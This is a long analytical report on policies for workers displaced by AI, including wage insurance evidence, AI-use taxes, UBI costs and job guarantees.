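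The finding may not hold for a large scheme. Fewer than 0.3% of people newly claiming unemployment benefits were eligible for this one, and employers did not know which applicants were eligible. *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the same economists' summary of the study, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would receive a top-up. People who search faster could also take jobs that others would have got, as can happen with hiring subsidies.

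The comparison group is another reason for caution. Some workers under 50 had to attend training courses to keep their benefits, and they counted as out of work while they did. The study suggests that the results do not depend on how generous the benefits were, but this finding comes from simulations. The main sample also included only layoffs where the economists expected many workers to use the scheme, although adding the other layoffs did not change the conclusions.

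An earlier paper, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), reported less favorable results. It used records from Virginia to compare workers aged 50 to 54 with workers aged 45 to 49. It found that wage insurance raised employment in the short run, but that its long-run effects might be similar to those of training. The later paper argues that this comparison understates the benefit because employment falls with age anyway, which hides the jump in employment at 50.

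### Why Canada and Germany had weaker results

Canada tested a more generous formula in the mid-1990s in a randomised trial, the Earnings Supplement Project. *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) reports the results, and *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) reviews them for the Canadian government. The trial offered 75% of the gap between old and new earnings, up to C$250 a week, to people who had permanently lost a job they had held for at least three years. To qualify, they had to find a full-time job with a new employer or at a new location within 26 weeks. Payments could continue until two years after the offer.

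The supplement raised the share who found full-time work within those 26 weeks by 4.4 percentage points. But after 15 months, average earnings were 4.6% lower in the group offered the supplement than in the comparison group, perhaps because a few people took lower-paid jobs than they otherwise would have. Unemployment benefits barely changed, so the government recovered almost none of its spending. The net cost over 15 months was C$1,340 for each person offered the supplement, before counting income tax on the payments. Those people were only C$569 better off on average, because part of the money replaced lost earnings.

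Germany's scheme, the *Entgeltsicherung*, covered half the wage loss in the first year and 30% in the second for displaced workers aged 50 or over. According to Hyman and colleagues, few people used it. When researchers told eligible workers about it, awareness rose but participation increased only slightly. The estimated effects on employment were too imprecise to be informative. Other German evaluations found very small effects.

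| | United States | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss covered | 50% | 75% | 50%, then 30% |
| Main obstacle to getting paid | Proof that trade caused the layoff | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Application before starting the job |
| Effect on employment | 8 to 17 points higher over two years | 4.4 points more in full-time work within 26 weeks | Unclear or very small |
| Effect on the public budget | Net saving | Net cost | No clear estimate |

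The 26-week deadline for finding a job probably explains much of the difference between Canada and the United States. Six in ten Canadians in the supplement group did not find a suitable job in time, and only two in ten ever received a payment. Before 2009, the pilot version of the American scheme had the same deadline, and few people received payments then either. In the American study, people just too young for wage insurance spent almost 18 months out of work on average, so a six-month deadline would have excluded many of the workers who most needed help.

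The obstacles were different in Germany, where workers had to apply before they started the new job, when many did not yet know about the scheme. They also struggled to get approval for jobs outside collective agreements, and placement agencies took little interest in programmes for older workers. A payment that starts automatically when a new employer reports a lower wage would avoid most of these problems.

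The Canadian supplement was badly designed, but its results should still lower expectations, because random assignment makes them more reliable than a comparison that has to correct for disability benefits. People in Voyer's focus groups said the supplement did not make them search harder but led them to consider a wider range of jobs. Wage insurance without a tight deadline probably gets people back to work somewhat sooner. The claim that it pays for itself is based on one small American scheme.

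According to Voyer, a government should not expect a supplement like Canada's to get people back to work much faster, but it could be quite successful at compensating people who bear the costs of economic change. Canadians who received payments got an average of C$8,705 over 64 weeks of full-time work. For the analyst whose pay has fallen from $60 to $25, this compensation may matter more than finding the job a month earlier.

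Wage insurance also depends on there being jobs to take. Voyer thought an earnings supplement was unlikely to succeed where even low-paid jobs are scarce. Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance had similar effects in American counties with high and low unemployment. This is encouraging, but differences between counties cannot show what would happen if demand for office workers fell everywhere at once.

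### What the proposals for AI would do

*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), from the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes federal wage insurance for people over a certain age who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI. Its example is a 56-year-old whose job disappears and whose new one pays much less. The plan does not set the minimum age, the share of the loss covered or a cap, so the first analyst could receive anything from a token sum to most of the lost income.

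Their plan would also create a national minimum unemployment benefit, let more people qualify and extend payments automatically when layoffs surge. For people like the graduate, it offers apprenticeships and lessons in using AI, which might eventually help them get a job but are not income support.

Robert Litan, who has backed wage insurance since the 1980s, published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* in October 2026. It presents transition insurance as protection for workers against disruption by AI. As with any such insurance, how much it helps well-paid workers will depend on its cap, and it can help people entering the workforce only if eligibility does not require a previous job.

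*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026 by the Washington research group Equitable Growth, argues for helping workers now despite uncertainty about the pace of job losses. In the group's March paper, Leibenluft had favoured better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those affected by AI. The March paper favours wage insurance over retraining for older workers. For younger ones, it recommends income support combined with training for occupations where local employers are hiring.

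Age limits make sense if older workers have less time to benefit from retraining, but they fit badly with the evidence on who has been affected so far. A scheme for people over 50 would miss young workers in exposed occupations, even those who had held a job and lost it. Nobody knows whether wage insurance would work as well for a 30-year-old analyst. The payments might speed up the analyst's return to work, or they might discourage training that would be useful for another 35 years.

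Equitable Growth has argued that social insurance should help both new entrants and people who have lost a job to search for good jobs. Ordinary unemployment insurance only covers the second group, so making it last longer, as the Senate Democrats' bill would, would not help new graduates. A jobseeker's benefit that does not depend on past earnings would reach them, as would a partial basic income.

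### Proving that AI caused a job loss

Suppose a bank cuts 50 of its 200 analysts in a year when it buys an AI system, loses a large client and moves some work abroad. No inspector could say which of the 50 lost their jobs to AI. An analyst at a rival firm that uses no AI might also lose a job because the bank can now undercut the firm's prices. A restaurant cook's pay might fall because former analysts are applying for kitchen work. Workers like the rival's analyst and the cook lose income because of AI, but few of them would qualify for a subsidy that requires AI use at their own employer.

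Job losses from trade were easier to trace than those from AI, but the American government still found it hard to decide who qualified for trade aid. Its investigators had to separate the effects of imports from those of automation. According to Equitable Growth, the original scheme, created in 1962, approved none of its first 26 applications in more than six years. Congress later loosened the test, and the approval rate reached 81% in 1980. It fell below 15% in 1981 and 1982, when officials in the Reagan administration judged claims more strictly. When aid depends on why workers lost their jobs, officials can shrink a programme without abolishing it by applying that test more strictly.

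People also often waited months or years after a layoff for help, and the programme missed most of the people it was meant for. By one estimate that Leibenluft cites, competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006.

Making eligibility depend on whether AI caused the layoff would also give employers a reason to change what they report. Most would blame AI if that got their former staff an extra $10,000 at no cost to the firm, but they would blame something else if the government taxed firms for each job lost to AI. Either way, the layoff figures that policymakers rely on would become less informative.

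Graduates who can't find work cannot prove that AI is the cause, because there is no layoff to investigate and no one can identify which applicants a firm would have hired without an AI system. Much of the decline in office work seems to come from reduced hiring, so a scheme that required such proof would exclude the largest group that AI may have affected.

### Should eligibility ignore the cause?

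The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favours stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason. The case for this is partly about fairness, since people who lose their jobs still have rent to pay, whatever the reason. Leibenluft calls it perverse to give much more generous help to a well-paid worker displaced by AI than to a low-paid worker laid off for another reason.

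Wage insurance raises a similar problem even if it is paid regardless of why a worker lost their job. A former analyst who now works as a cook for $12 an hour could receive another $24 an hour, while a cook who has always earned $12 receives nothing. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) suggests funding wage insurance through taxes on employed workers, so that people help fund the payments they receive. If contributions rise with pay, the analyst has paid more for the larger benefit, but the cook still needs a low-wage subsidy or other help.

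The main argument against covering everyone is that millions of people change jobs in ordinary times, and many recover their old pay without help. Paying them would cost a lot and change little. Dynan and colleagues also point out that covering everyone could have undesirable effects in industries that are doing well, such as encouraging people to take easier jobs at lower pay.

There is also a political argument for aiming a scheme at one cause of job loss. Leibenluft cites research on the 2004 election which found that voters punished the governing party more for job losses due to foreign competition than for other job losses, especially where more applicants had been refused trade assistance. Visible help for people displaced by AI might reduce pressure to restrict the technology, but a programme that promises help and then rejects most applicants could make the anger worse.

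As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting wage insurance to losses that look structural, without asking what caused them. The evidence could be a mass layoff, falling employment in the person's occupation or a large drop in pay in the new job. Leibenluft similarly proposes that people in high-risk occupations qualify automatically when they lose their jobs.

The drop in pay is the simplest of these tests, because tax records already show it. A scheme could cover anyone who held a job for at least three years and then took one that paid at least 20% less. Both analysts would qualify, and so would a factory worker displaced by imports, but someone who moved from $30 an hour to $28 would not. Canada's trial required three years in the old job and no proof of cause, so this part of the design is workable. Voluntary moves would still need a separate check, since an employee who leaves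 a demanding $60 job for an easy $25 one has the same pay record as someone displaced by AI.

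## What would it cost, and what could pay for it?

The Glasner and Ozimek subsidy would cost the United States roughly $60 billion to $85 billion a year at today's wages, and far more if employers responded by cutting pay. A UBI of $10,000 a year would cost about $3 trillion, though the government could recover much of that by taxing recipients. If AI lowers wages, the need for support will grow while the tax base that now funds it shrinks.

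### The bill for the wage subsidy

Glasner and Ozimek estimate that the subsidy would cost $12,800 a year for a full-time worker paid $8 an hour and $6,400 for one paid $12, but they give no total. When a reader asked for one, EIG promised a follow-up. Glasner has built a *wage subsidy simulator* that combines survey data on wages with tax and benefit rules, but its public version is offline. Glasner's *policy* page still lists the fiscal cost as an open question.

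The total cost can be roughly estimated from the 21 million workers paid less than $16 an hour. Most of them are close to the $16 target. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) counts 14 million workers below $15, which suggests that about a third of the 21 million are within a dollar of the target. EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* puts full-time pay at the tenth percentile at $30,279 a year, or about $14.56 an hour. A job at that wage would qualify for a subsidy of only $2,300 a year.

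| Assumption about the 21 million workers | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| All earn $12, full-time | $134 billion |
| 14 million average $12.50 and 7 million average $15.50, full-time | $84 billion |
| The same wages, but 1,500 hours a year | $63 billion |
| Employers cut every wage to the $7.25 floor, full-time | $294 billion |

The second and third rows are the most plausible starting points, although the $12.50 average is a guess. Their costs are close to that of the EITC, which Glasner put at about $70 billion a year in an interview with the podcaster Katie Gatti Tassin.

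The last row is an extreme case, but it shows that falling wages are the main risk to the budget. If employers cut the wages of all 21 million full-time workers by $1 an hour, the bill would rise by about $34 billion, and people now paid slightly more than $16 an hour would start to qualify. EIG expects competition for workers to limit such cuts.

The estimates also leave out people whom the subsidy draws into work. Every million of these workers earning $10 an hour would add $9.6 billion to the cost. On the other hand, the proposal excludes gig workers, which would lower the cost relative to the estimates. The early cost would also be lower under one of EIG's two options for running the subsidy, which would begin with employers who volunteer to report hours through their payroll software. Workers at other firms would get nothing at first.

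### Why gross figures mislead

The gross cost of a policy is what the government pays out. The net cost subtracts what the government gets back in taxes and saves on other benefits. EIG would treat the subsidy as ordinary pay, so the government would recover some of it in both ways. If a worker who gets $6,400 pays 15% of it in tax and loses another 25% in reduced benefits, the net cost is $3,840. At the same rates, an $84 billion programme would have a net cost of about $50 billion. The worker also keeps only $3,840, because everything the government recovers comes out of the worker's gain.

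The government saves money when a person leaves a $15,000 benefit for an $8-an-hour job. It pays a $12,800 subsidy but no longer pays the benefit, for a net saving of $2,200. The savings from about six such people would cover the subsidy for one person who was already working at $8 an hour.

The difference between gross and net cost is much larger for UBI. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* gives the $3 trillion estimate, which it says is about three-fourths of the federal budget. That share is out of date because federal spending has grown to around $7 trillion, but the sum is still very large. The article also quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who objects that governments should avoid paying money to the same people they collect it from.

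In the earlier example of ten adults, the UBI costs $150,000 and the wage subsidy with a benefit costs $40,600. But if the seven higher earners alone pay for the subsidy, they give up less under the UBI. The UBI's gross cost overstates what they give up because $105,000 of it goes to them, and they return all of that in tax.

Acemoglu's objection still has some force, because collecting money in order to hand it back requires higher tax rates. Switzerland's proposed UBI of 2,500 francs a month, which voters rejected in 2016, illustrates the problem. The Swiss government put the gross cost at about 208 billion francs a year. It expected to recover 55 billion by replacing existing benefits and 128 billion by deducting up to 2,500 francs a month from each person's earnings, which left a gap of 25 billion. The gap makes the plan look much more affordable than the gross cost does, but neither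 figure reflects the fact that someone earning less than 2,500 francs a month would have gained nothing by working.

### How the bills change as AI lowers wages

Suppose AI affects 10 million full-time workers who now earn $25 an hour and pay a quarter of their earnings in tax. The table shows how much the annual cost of three kinds of support would change and how much tax revenue would be lost. The income-tested guarantee is the negative income tax from the first section, which pays up to $10,000 and stops when earnings reach $20,000.

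| What happens to them | Wage subsidy | $15,000 benefit for people without work | Income-tested guarantee | Lost tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage falls to $18 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $35 billion |
| Wage falls to $10 | $96 billion | $0 | $0 | $75 billion |
| They lose their jobs | $0 | $150 billion | $100 billion | $125 billion |

If these workers end up at $10 an hour, the cost of the subsidy roughly doubles. If they find no work, the subsidy costs nothing extra, and they rely entirely on unemployment support. A government that budgets only for a wage subsidy is therefore unprepared for mass unemployment.

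The subsidy could also shrink just when workers need more help, because its target is tied to the median wage. If AI lowered the median wage from $20 to $16, the target would fall to $12.80. A worker paid $10 would then get $2.24 an hour instead of $4.80, and subsidizing the 10 million workers would cost about $45 billion instead of $96 billion. The government could prevent this by freezing the target when the median falls.

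An income-tested guarantee looks much cheaper than a UBI only while most people have jobs. For 100 adults, a $10,000 UBI always costs $1 million. If five have no earnings and the rest earn more than $20,000, the guarantee costs $50,000. With 50 out of work it costs $500,000, and with all 100 out of work it costs $1 million, the same as the UBI.

The gross cost of the UBI stays the same as people lose their jobs, but its net cost rises because people without earnings pay no income tax. Most of the funding in the Swiss plan depended on wages, so that funding would have disappeared as the jobs did.

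### When wages are a shrinking tax base

In 2023, personal income taxes and social security contributions supplied about half of all tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask what happens to tax systems like these if machines become able to do nearly all valuable work. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national output, is

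*s* / (1 + *εs*)

where *s* is labour's share of output and *ε* is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1%. The revenue can never exceed labour's share, and it falls short of that share because people work less as the tax rises. With an *ε* of 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, as a share of output |
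|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All American taxes together come to about 25% of output. If labour's share of output fell below about 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much. Governments would struggle to raise it long before then, since few voters would accept a wage tax rate of 83%.

These are shares of output, not amounts of money. If AI doubled output while labour's share halved, total wages would stay the same, and so would the revenue from taxing them. The government could still afford a $10,000 payment at the same tax rates, but not one that rose in line with national income.

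### What else could the government tax?

| Tax | Effect on the use of AI | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Little, if businesses' own purchases are exempt | Households when they spend, including those living on wealth |
| Capital income | Slows investment, including in AI, unless it falls only on excess profits | Owners at first; workers and customers too if investment falls |
| Computing equipment | Slows the building of AI capacity | AI companies, their investors and their customers |
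| AI use | Slows business use, unless it applies only to households | Mostly customers |

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption once labour's share of income has fallen. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, so people who live off their wealth pay it too. It doesn't penalise saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later. It still discourages work, since each hour's pay buys less, but this effect matters less as the economy depends less on human labour.

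By one estimate, replacing every American tax with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, so a $100 purchase would cost $137.50. Paying for a $3 trillion UBI, about a tenth of US output, would add roughly 15 percentage points to that rate. An $84 billion wage subsidy would add less than half a point.

People on low incomes spend a larger share of what they earn, so a consumption tax alone takes a larger share of their income. An equal payment to everyone reverses this. With a 15% tax and a $10,000 annual payment, anyone who buys less than about $66,700 worth of goods a year, before the tax is added, receives more than they pay. If the tax funded a wage subsidy instead, people without jobs would pay the tax and get nothing back. High tax rates would encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home.

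Korinek and Lockwood divide the return on capital into the normal return, which investors need to go ahead with a project, and rents, which are anything above that. If a company would build a data centre for a return of 8% and actually earns 20%, the government could in theory tax the other 12 percentage points without stopping the project. In practice it is hard to tell rents from the reward for taking a risk, because gains from the companies that succeed have to cover losses from those that fail. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the normal return only if practical limits kept the consumption tax too low.

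Growiec and colleagues give taxes on capital a much larger role. They argue that once AI can do every essential task, software will be plentiful and the machines that run it will be scarce, so nearly all income will go to the owners of those machines. Taxing that income and sharing the revenue equally would reduce inequality, unless owners moved their capital abroad. But their framework doesn't model how people decide what to save, so it can't be used to estimate how much investment the tax would discourage. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption mainly because taxing capital discourages investment.

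International agreement would limit capital flight. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests building on the existing global minimum tax by charging the most profitable companies a higher rate. This would come closer to taxing economic rents than a flat rate would, although high profits are only a rough sign of such rents.

A tax on computing equipment would raise the cost of building AI capacity, and so the price of using AI. Korinek and Lockwood would leave such taxes for a much later stage, when a consumption tax would miss much of the economy because autonomous AI systems use up resources without producing anything people consume. In a simple version of that case, the best annual tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%.

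### Taxes on AI use

Most of the American proposals of 2026 would tax AI use. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a fixed charge per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies measure and bill for usage. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use.

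A fixed charge per token would quickly become too large relative to the price, because prices per token have been falling by a factor of roughly 200 a year, according to a critic whom Wossnig cites. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 10% of a $10 price, but if that price fell 200-fold to $0.05, the charge would be 20 times the price. A percentage levy avoids this problem but needs a very large market. To raise $84 billion, a 10% surcharge would need $840 billion of AI sales, and a 3% levy $2.8 trillion.

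Like the 10% automation tax discussed earlier, a 10% surcharge would change a firm's choice between AI and a person only where AI is barely cheaper. Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to households' use, as part of an ordinary sales tax, to avoid taxing firms for producing more efficiently. This would make the tax base even smaller.

Economists also disagree about whether the revenue would last. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first and then become irrelevant, because AI software's share of income falls towards zero as the software becomes abundant. In Wossnig's main simulations, the owners of AI instead keep collecting licence fees worth about an eighth of national output. The results differ because Wossnig assumes that AI companies can keep charging well above their costs, while Growiec and colleagues expect payments to follow roughly what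 each input adds to production. Strong competition between AI companies would therefore make AI cheaper for customers and leave less to tax.

The best tax also depends on where the AI companies' owners live. When a British firm replaces a bookkeeper with an American AI system, Britain loses the tax on the bookkeeper's wages, and the licence fee leaves the country. Wossnig finds that British taxes on company profits, robots or computing would leave most of that fee untaxed, and that only a levy on AI sales in Britain or on payments going abroad would capture it. The United States could tax the owners through progressive income taxes and wealth taxes, because most of them live there. These results come from one simulation, but the point about licence fees follows from ordinary tax rules.

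### Paying before the gains arrive

Job losses could come before the growth meant to pay for support. Martin Ford, who has long written about automation, told Quartz that AI may need less capability to replace office workers than to transform the economy. In that case, unemployment would rise while profits were still modest, and the government would have to borrow or raise other taxes.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments prepare by setting up public funds that buy shares in AI companies early. If AI companies do well, the funds grow along with the need for support, and the government does not have to tax new investment to get its share. Growiec and colleagues prefer to give each person a stake they cannot sell, so that income from it rises automatically with the value of capital.

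The amount of money required limits what a fund could do at first. A fund earning 4% a year would need about $2.1 trillion to pay for a wage subsidy costing $84 billion a year. To pay for a UBI costing $3 trillion a year, it would need $75 trillion, about two and a half times the annual output of the United States.

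## Should support depend on having a job if jobs run short?

A wage subsidy gives nothing to people no employer will hire. While jobs are plentiful, this encourages people to take one. If jobs run short, people can search as hard as the state asks and still have no income, so they would need some support that does not depend on having a job. The state might still have reason to pay people to work if work benefits them or others in ways that wages do not reflect.

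### What the job requirement achieves when jobs are scarce

Suppose 100 people in a town want work, but employers will hire only 80 of them at the $7.25 wage floor. A larger subsidy would make all 100 more eager to find a job, but 20 would still have neither a wage nor the subsidy. Requiring people to have a job would affect only which 20 go without. They would probably include many beginners, older workers and people in poor health, because employers with a choice tend to pass them over. People who cannot take a job because they look after a relative would also get nothing.

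A job requirement is more effective if wages can fall. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) points out that surplus workers push wages down, which makes it profitable to create more jobs. Without the wage floor, all 100 people in the town might find work at $4 an hour, and the job shortage would lead to low pay instead of unemployment. A wage subsidy could then reach everyone, but the state would be paying most of their income and would have lost the wage floor, its simplest protection against fake jobs.

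### When wages no longer cover the cost of living

Korinek and Juelfs ask what happens if the market wage falls below the cost of keeping a person alive. This could happen even if machines could not do everything. In their example, someone still has to switch the machines on each morning, but one person is enough.

In their model, a person needs *c₀* a year to survive, receives *T* from sources other than work, and could earn at most *w* by working all the time.

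- If *T* + *w* is less than *c₀*, the person cannot survive, however much they work.
- If *T* is less than *c₀* but *T* + *w* is not, the person has to work.
- If *T* is more than *c₀*, the person should work only if *w* is above *v*′ / *u*′, where *v*′ is the value of the first bit of free time they would give up and *u*′ is the value of one more dollar to spend.

An extra dollar matters less to people who already have more, so the wage that makes work worthwhile rises with *T*. Suppose survival costs $10,000 a year and *v*′ / *u*′ is half of whatever income a person has above that. Someone with $20,000 a year from other sources should turn down work that could earn them at most $5,000 a year, and someone with $50,000 should turn down work that could earn them at most $20,000.

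When wages are too low to live on, people's income has to come from capital or benefits. Few people could rely on their own capital, since the median American family's wealth equals only about two years of its income. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that in that case a universal basic income would be better than support that requires work.

They also find that as an economy gets richer, or as labour becomes less valuable, the least productive people should stop working first, because they give up as much free time as anyone else but produce less. A low-wage subsidy instead encourages them to keep working, since it offers the most to people whose work is worth least. However, the finding assumes an ideal economy in which the government knows how productive everyone is and can share out income without affecting anyone's behaviour. Saez's case for subsidising low-paid work recognises that governments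 can do neither. The two arguments are compatible, but Saez's weakens as the value of the work approaches zero, because moving someone into a job then adds little output and requires a larger subsidy.

### Paying for benefits that wages leave out

Many people like their work for reasons other than money. This alone does not justify a subsidy, because people already take it into account when they decide whether to work. In Korinek and Juelfs' model, someone who enjoys a job enough will keep doing it unpaid if they have another income.

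A subsidy makes sense if work also benefits other people, for example by making society more stable, or if workers underestimate how much it benefits them. Someone who spends lonely days at home might be happier in a job but not realise it. In dollars per hour, the best subsidy is

*s* = *E* + (*B* − *P*)

where *E* is what the person's work is worth to others beyond the output the employer pays for, *B* is the true value of the job's non-money benefits to the worker, and *P* is the value the worker expects. If an hour of work is worth $2 to others, and gives the worker $6 worth of structure and purpose but the worker expects only $3 worth, the subsidy should be $5. If the worker expects the full $6, it should be $2.

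The formula can also justify a tax on work, for example because commuters delay one another, or because some people work long hours believing it makes them happy when they would be happier with their families. Korinek and Juelfs add that people disagree about which effects matter, so a work requirement lets some people impose their values on others. They expect that society could eventually find better ways to provide the benefits of work, but they call this a conjecture, and it does not follow from the model.

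This argument supports a different subsidy from Glasner and Ozimek's, which adds $6.40 an hour to an $8 wage and $0.80 to a $15 wage. There is no obvious reason why the $8 job's hidden benefits would be eight times as large as the $15 job's. A flat hourly payment would fit the argument better, and paying more to people on lower wages has to be justified by their need for money.

People with a basic income could still work for its own sake, as Korinek and Juelfs suggest, only if somebody offers them a job. No firm will do so, even at a wage of zero, if their work is worth less than the other costs of employing them. Korinek and Juelfs accept that the state might need to support jobs for people who want them during the transition.

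### Jobs that customers want a person to do

Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human. Korinek and Juelfs call these nostalgic jobs and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. The jobs last only if three conditions hold:

- Customers can tell a person from a machine.
- They still prefer the person when the machine does the job as well or better.
- They have enough income to pay for the person's time.

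The second condition may fail where mistakes do serious harm. If AI judges were fairer than human ones, insisting on a human judge would harm defendants. The condition seems more likely to hold for live music or a barber's conversation, where the person is part of what the customer is buying.

Even if all three conditions hold, there may be too few of these jobs. If people spent a tenth of their income on services from humans, and all of it went to workers earning the average income, those services would employ only about one person in ten. If more workers competed for the same spending, pay would be lower. A wage subsidy could work well here because customers want the service and employers can pay something for it. A UBI would help by giving more people the money to buy it.

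### What do people lose when they lose a job?

Supporters of wage subsidies often argue that a job provides things cash cannot. Phelps wanted low-paid people to support themselves through work, not merely to have more money. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, objects that a UBI ignores the purpose and social connection people get from contributing. He would rather spend the gains from AI on millions of new jobs in care, teaching and counselling.

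*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, September 2026), a review by researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, reports that losing a job usually harms mental health and life satisfaction by more than the loss of income explains. In a Danish study of plant closures, workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare state. But unemployed people's day-to-day mood is often about as good as that of people with jobs, because they spend more time on leisure.

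The evidence is stronger for some benefits of work than for others. In an Australian study of unemployed people, money trouble was the best predictor of poor wellbeing. A lack of status, daily structure or shared purpose also predicted it, but a lack of social contact did not. European surveys likewise show that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family. Cash would therefore address the largest problem in the Australian study, but not the loss of status or purpose.

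Retirement shows that people can live well without a job. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, about 70% of retirees felt much the same after they stopped working, 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and 5% felt better. People forced to retire by illness or layoffs did worse. Retirement also appears to speed up decline in memory and other mental abilities, so life satisfaction does not capture all of its effects.

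German researchers found that unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their incomes and daily routines barely changed. Nobody expected them to have a job any more, so much of the harm from unemployment may come from breaking the social rule that people of working age should have a job. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work, which suggests that the rule would weaken if joblessness became common. The rule would probably stay strong if AI displaced only some workers.

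These findings justify helping people who want jobs to find them, but they do not show that people will work only if they would otherwise lose support. Between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. The winners already had jobs, so their choices are weaker evidence about people who would have to start again in a worse job.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that a UBI alone would fall well short of protecting wellbeing. They left out studies of basic income, so they inferred this from other groups.

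### Would a subsidised job provide the same things?

A modest wage subsidy probably preserves most of what people value in a job. A kitchen porter whose wage the state tops up still cooks and cleans for real customers, and colleagues need not know about the subsidy. If the state pays the entire cost of a job, the job might still provide a routine, but a worker who knows that AI could do the same work for $1 may get little status or purpose from it.

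The closest evidence comes from public jobs. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, taking part added about a year to the men's lives and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. Public employees in Arab countries also report being happier than private ones, but in the Gulf states public jobs offered high pay and light workloads, and many young people stayed unemployed while they waited for one. The men in the Corps planted trees at a time when machines could not have done it more cheaply. Neither case shows how people feel about a job that exists only to keep them busy.

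Volunteering might provide some of the same benefits at a lower cost. Studies of older adults link as little as one or two hours a week to better health and greater life satisfaction. But healthier people are also more likely to volunteer, and retired people may need less structure than 30-year-olds.

### Ways to support people without jobs

| Design | What must a person without a job do? | Main difficulty |
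|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidy | Find an employer | No help if nobody will hire them |
| Participation income | Care, volunteer, study or look for work | Deciding what counts |
| Job guarantee | Accept a public job | Finding useful work at a reasonable cost |
| Small universal dividend | Nothing | Too little to live on at first |

People can qualify for Atkinson's participation income through paid work, caring for relatives, approved volunteering, study, or being unemployed but available for work. The last category matters most if jobs run short, because a person can qualify even if all their job applications fail.

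The state would have to decide which activities besides paid jobs qualify people for support. Sperling notes that looking after a neighbour's disabled child is a job but looking after one's own is not. Sperling would recognise serious unpaid care and community service, and sometimes pay for them, but only with clear standards and checks against fraud. Without such standards, an official would have to decide whether ten hours a week with a grandparent is enough, or whether running a football club counts as much as running a food bank.

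Checking whether people qualify can cost more than it saves. If 100 people claim $10,000 a year each and inspectors find that five do not qualify, the state saves $50,000. At $500 per check, the inspections also cost $50,000, so the state saves nothing overall, even if the inspectors make no mistakes. A loose test would make the scheme almost the same as a UBI but with more paperwork, while a strict one would exclude people whose contributions are hard to prove.

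The requirement could still be justified if voters would otherwise refuse to fund the support. In a poll that Sperling cites, Americans were asked about a world in which AI and robots do almost all paid work. By two to one, they preferred aid that depends on effort or contribution over unconditional aid.

#### A public job guarantee

A job guarantee would make the state the employer when nobody else will hire. In September, Democratic congresswoman Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution calling for an enforceable legal right to a job, with federal funding and local management (Pressley's office, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee*, 2026). The jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Under the earlier version, set out in Pressley's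 *Federal Jobs Guarantee Resolution* (2024), the jobs would come with health insurance and paid leave, and people could still claim unemployment benefits instead of taking a job.

The guarantee would help the 20 people in the town whom no employer will hire, including beginners and former prisoners. But a full-time guaranteed job at $25 an hour pays $50,000 a year, so most of the other 80 would want one too. If all 21 million Americans who earn less than $16 an hour moved into guaranteed jobs, their wages alone would cost about $1 trillion a year. Pressley wants the guarantee to push private employers into paying more. Some could, but a restaurant where an hour's work is worth $12 would lose its staff.

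Whether the jobs are worth funding depends on what people produce in them. If an hour of a guaranteed worker's time is worth $15 to the community, the $25 wage has a net cost of $10, or $20,000 a year. That is not much more than a $15,000 benefit, and the worker's income is far higher. If the hour is worth only $2, the net cost is $46,000.

Plenty of useful work needs doing now. Sperling reports that 8 million American students attend schools with no counsellor, and that only about 1.5 million skilled workers support the 8 to 16 million Americans with conditions such as autism and cerebral palsy. But Sperling accepts that many displaced workers could not or would not do these jobs. An accountant, for example, would need training to care for someone with dementia, and might still be bad at it.

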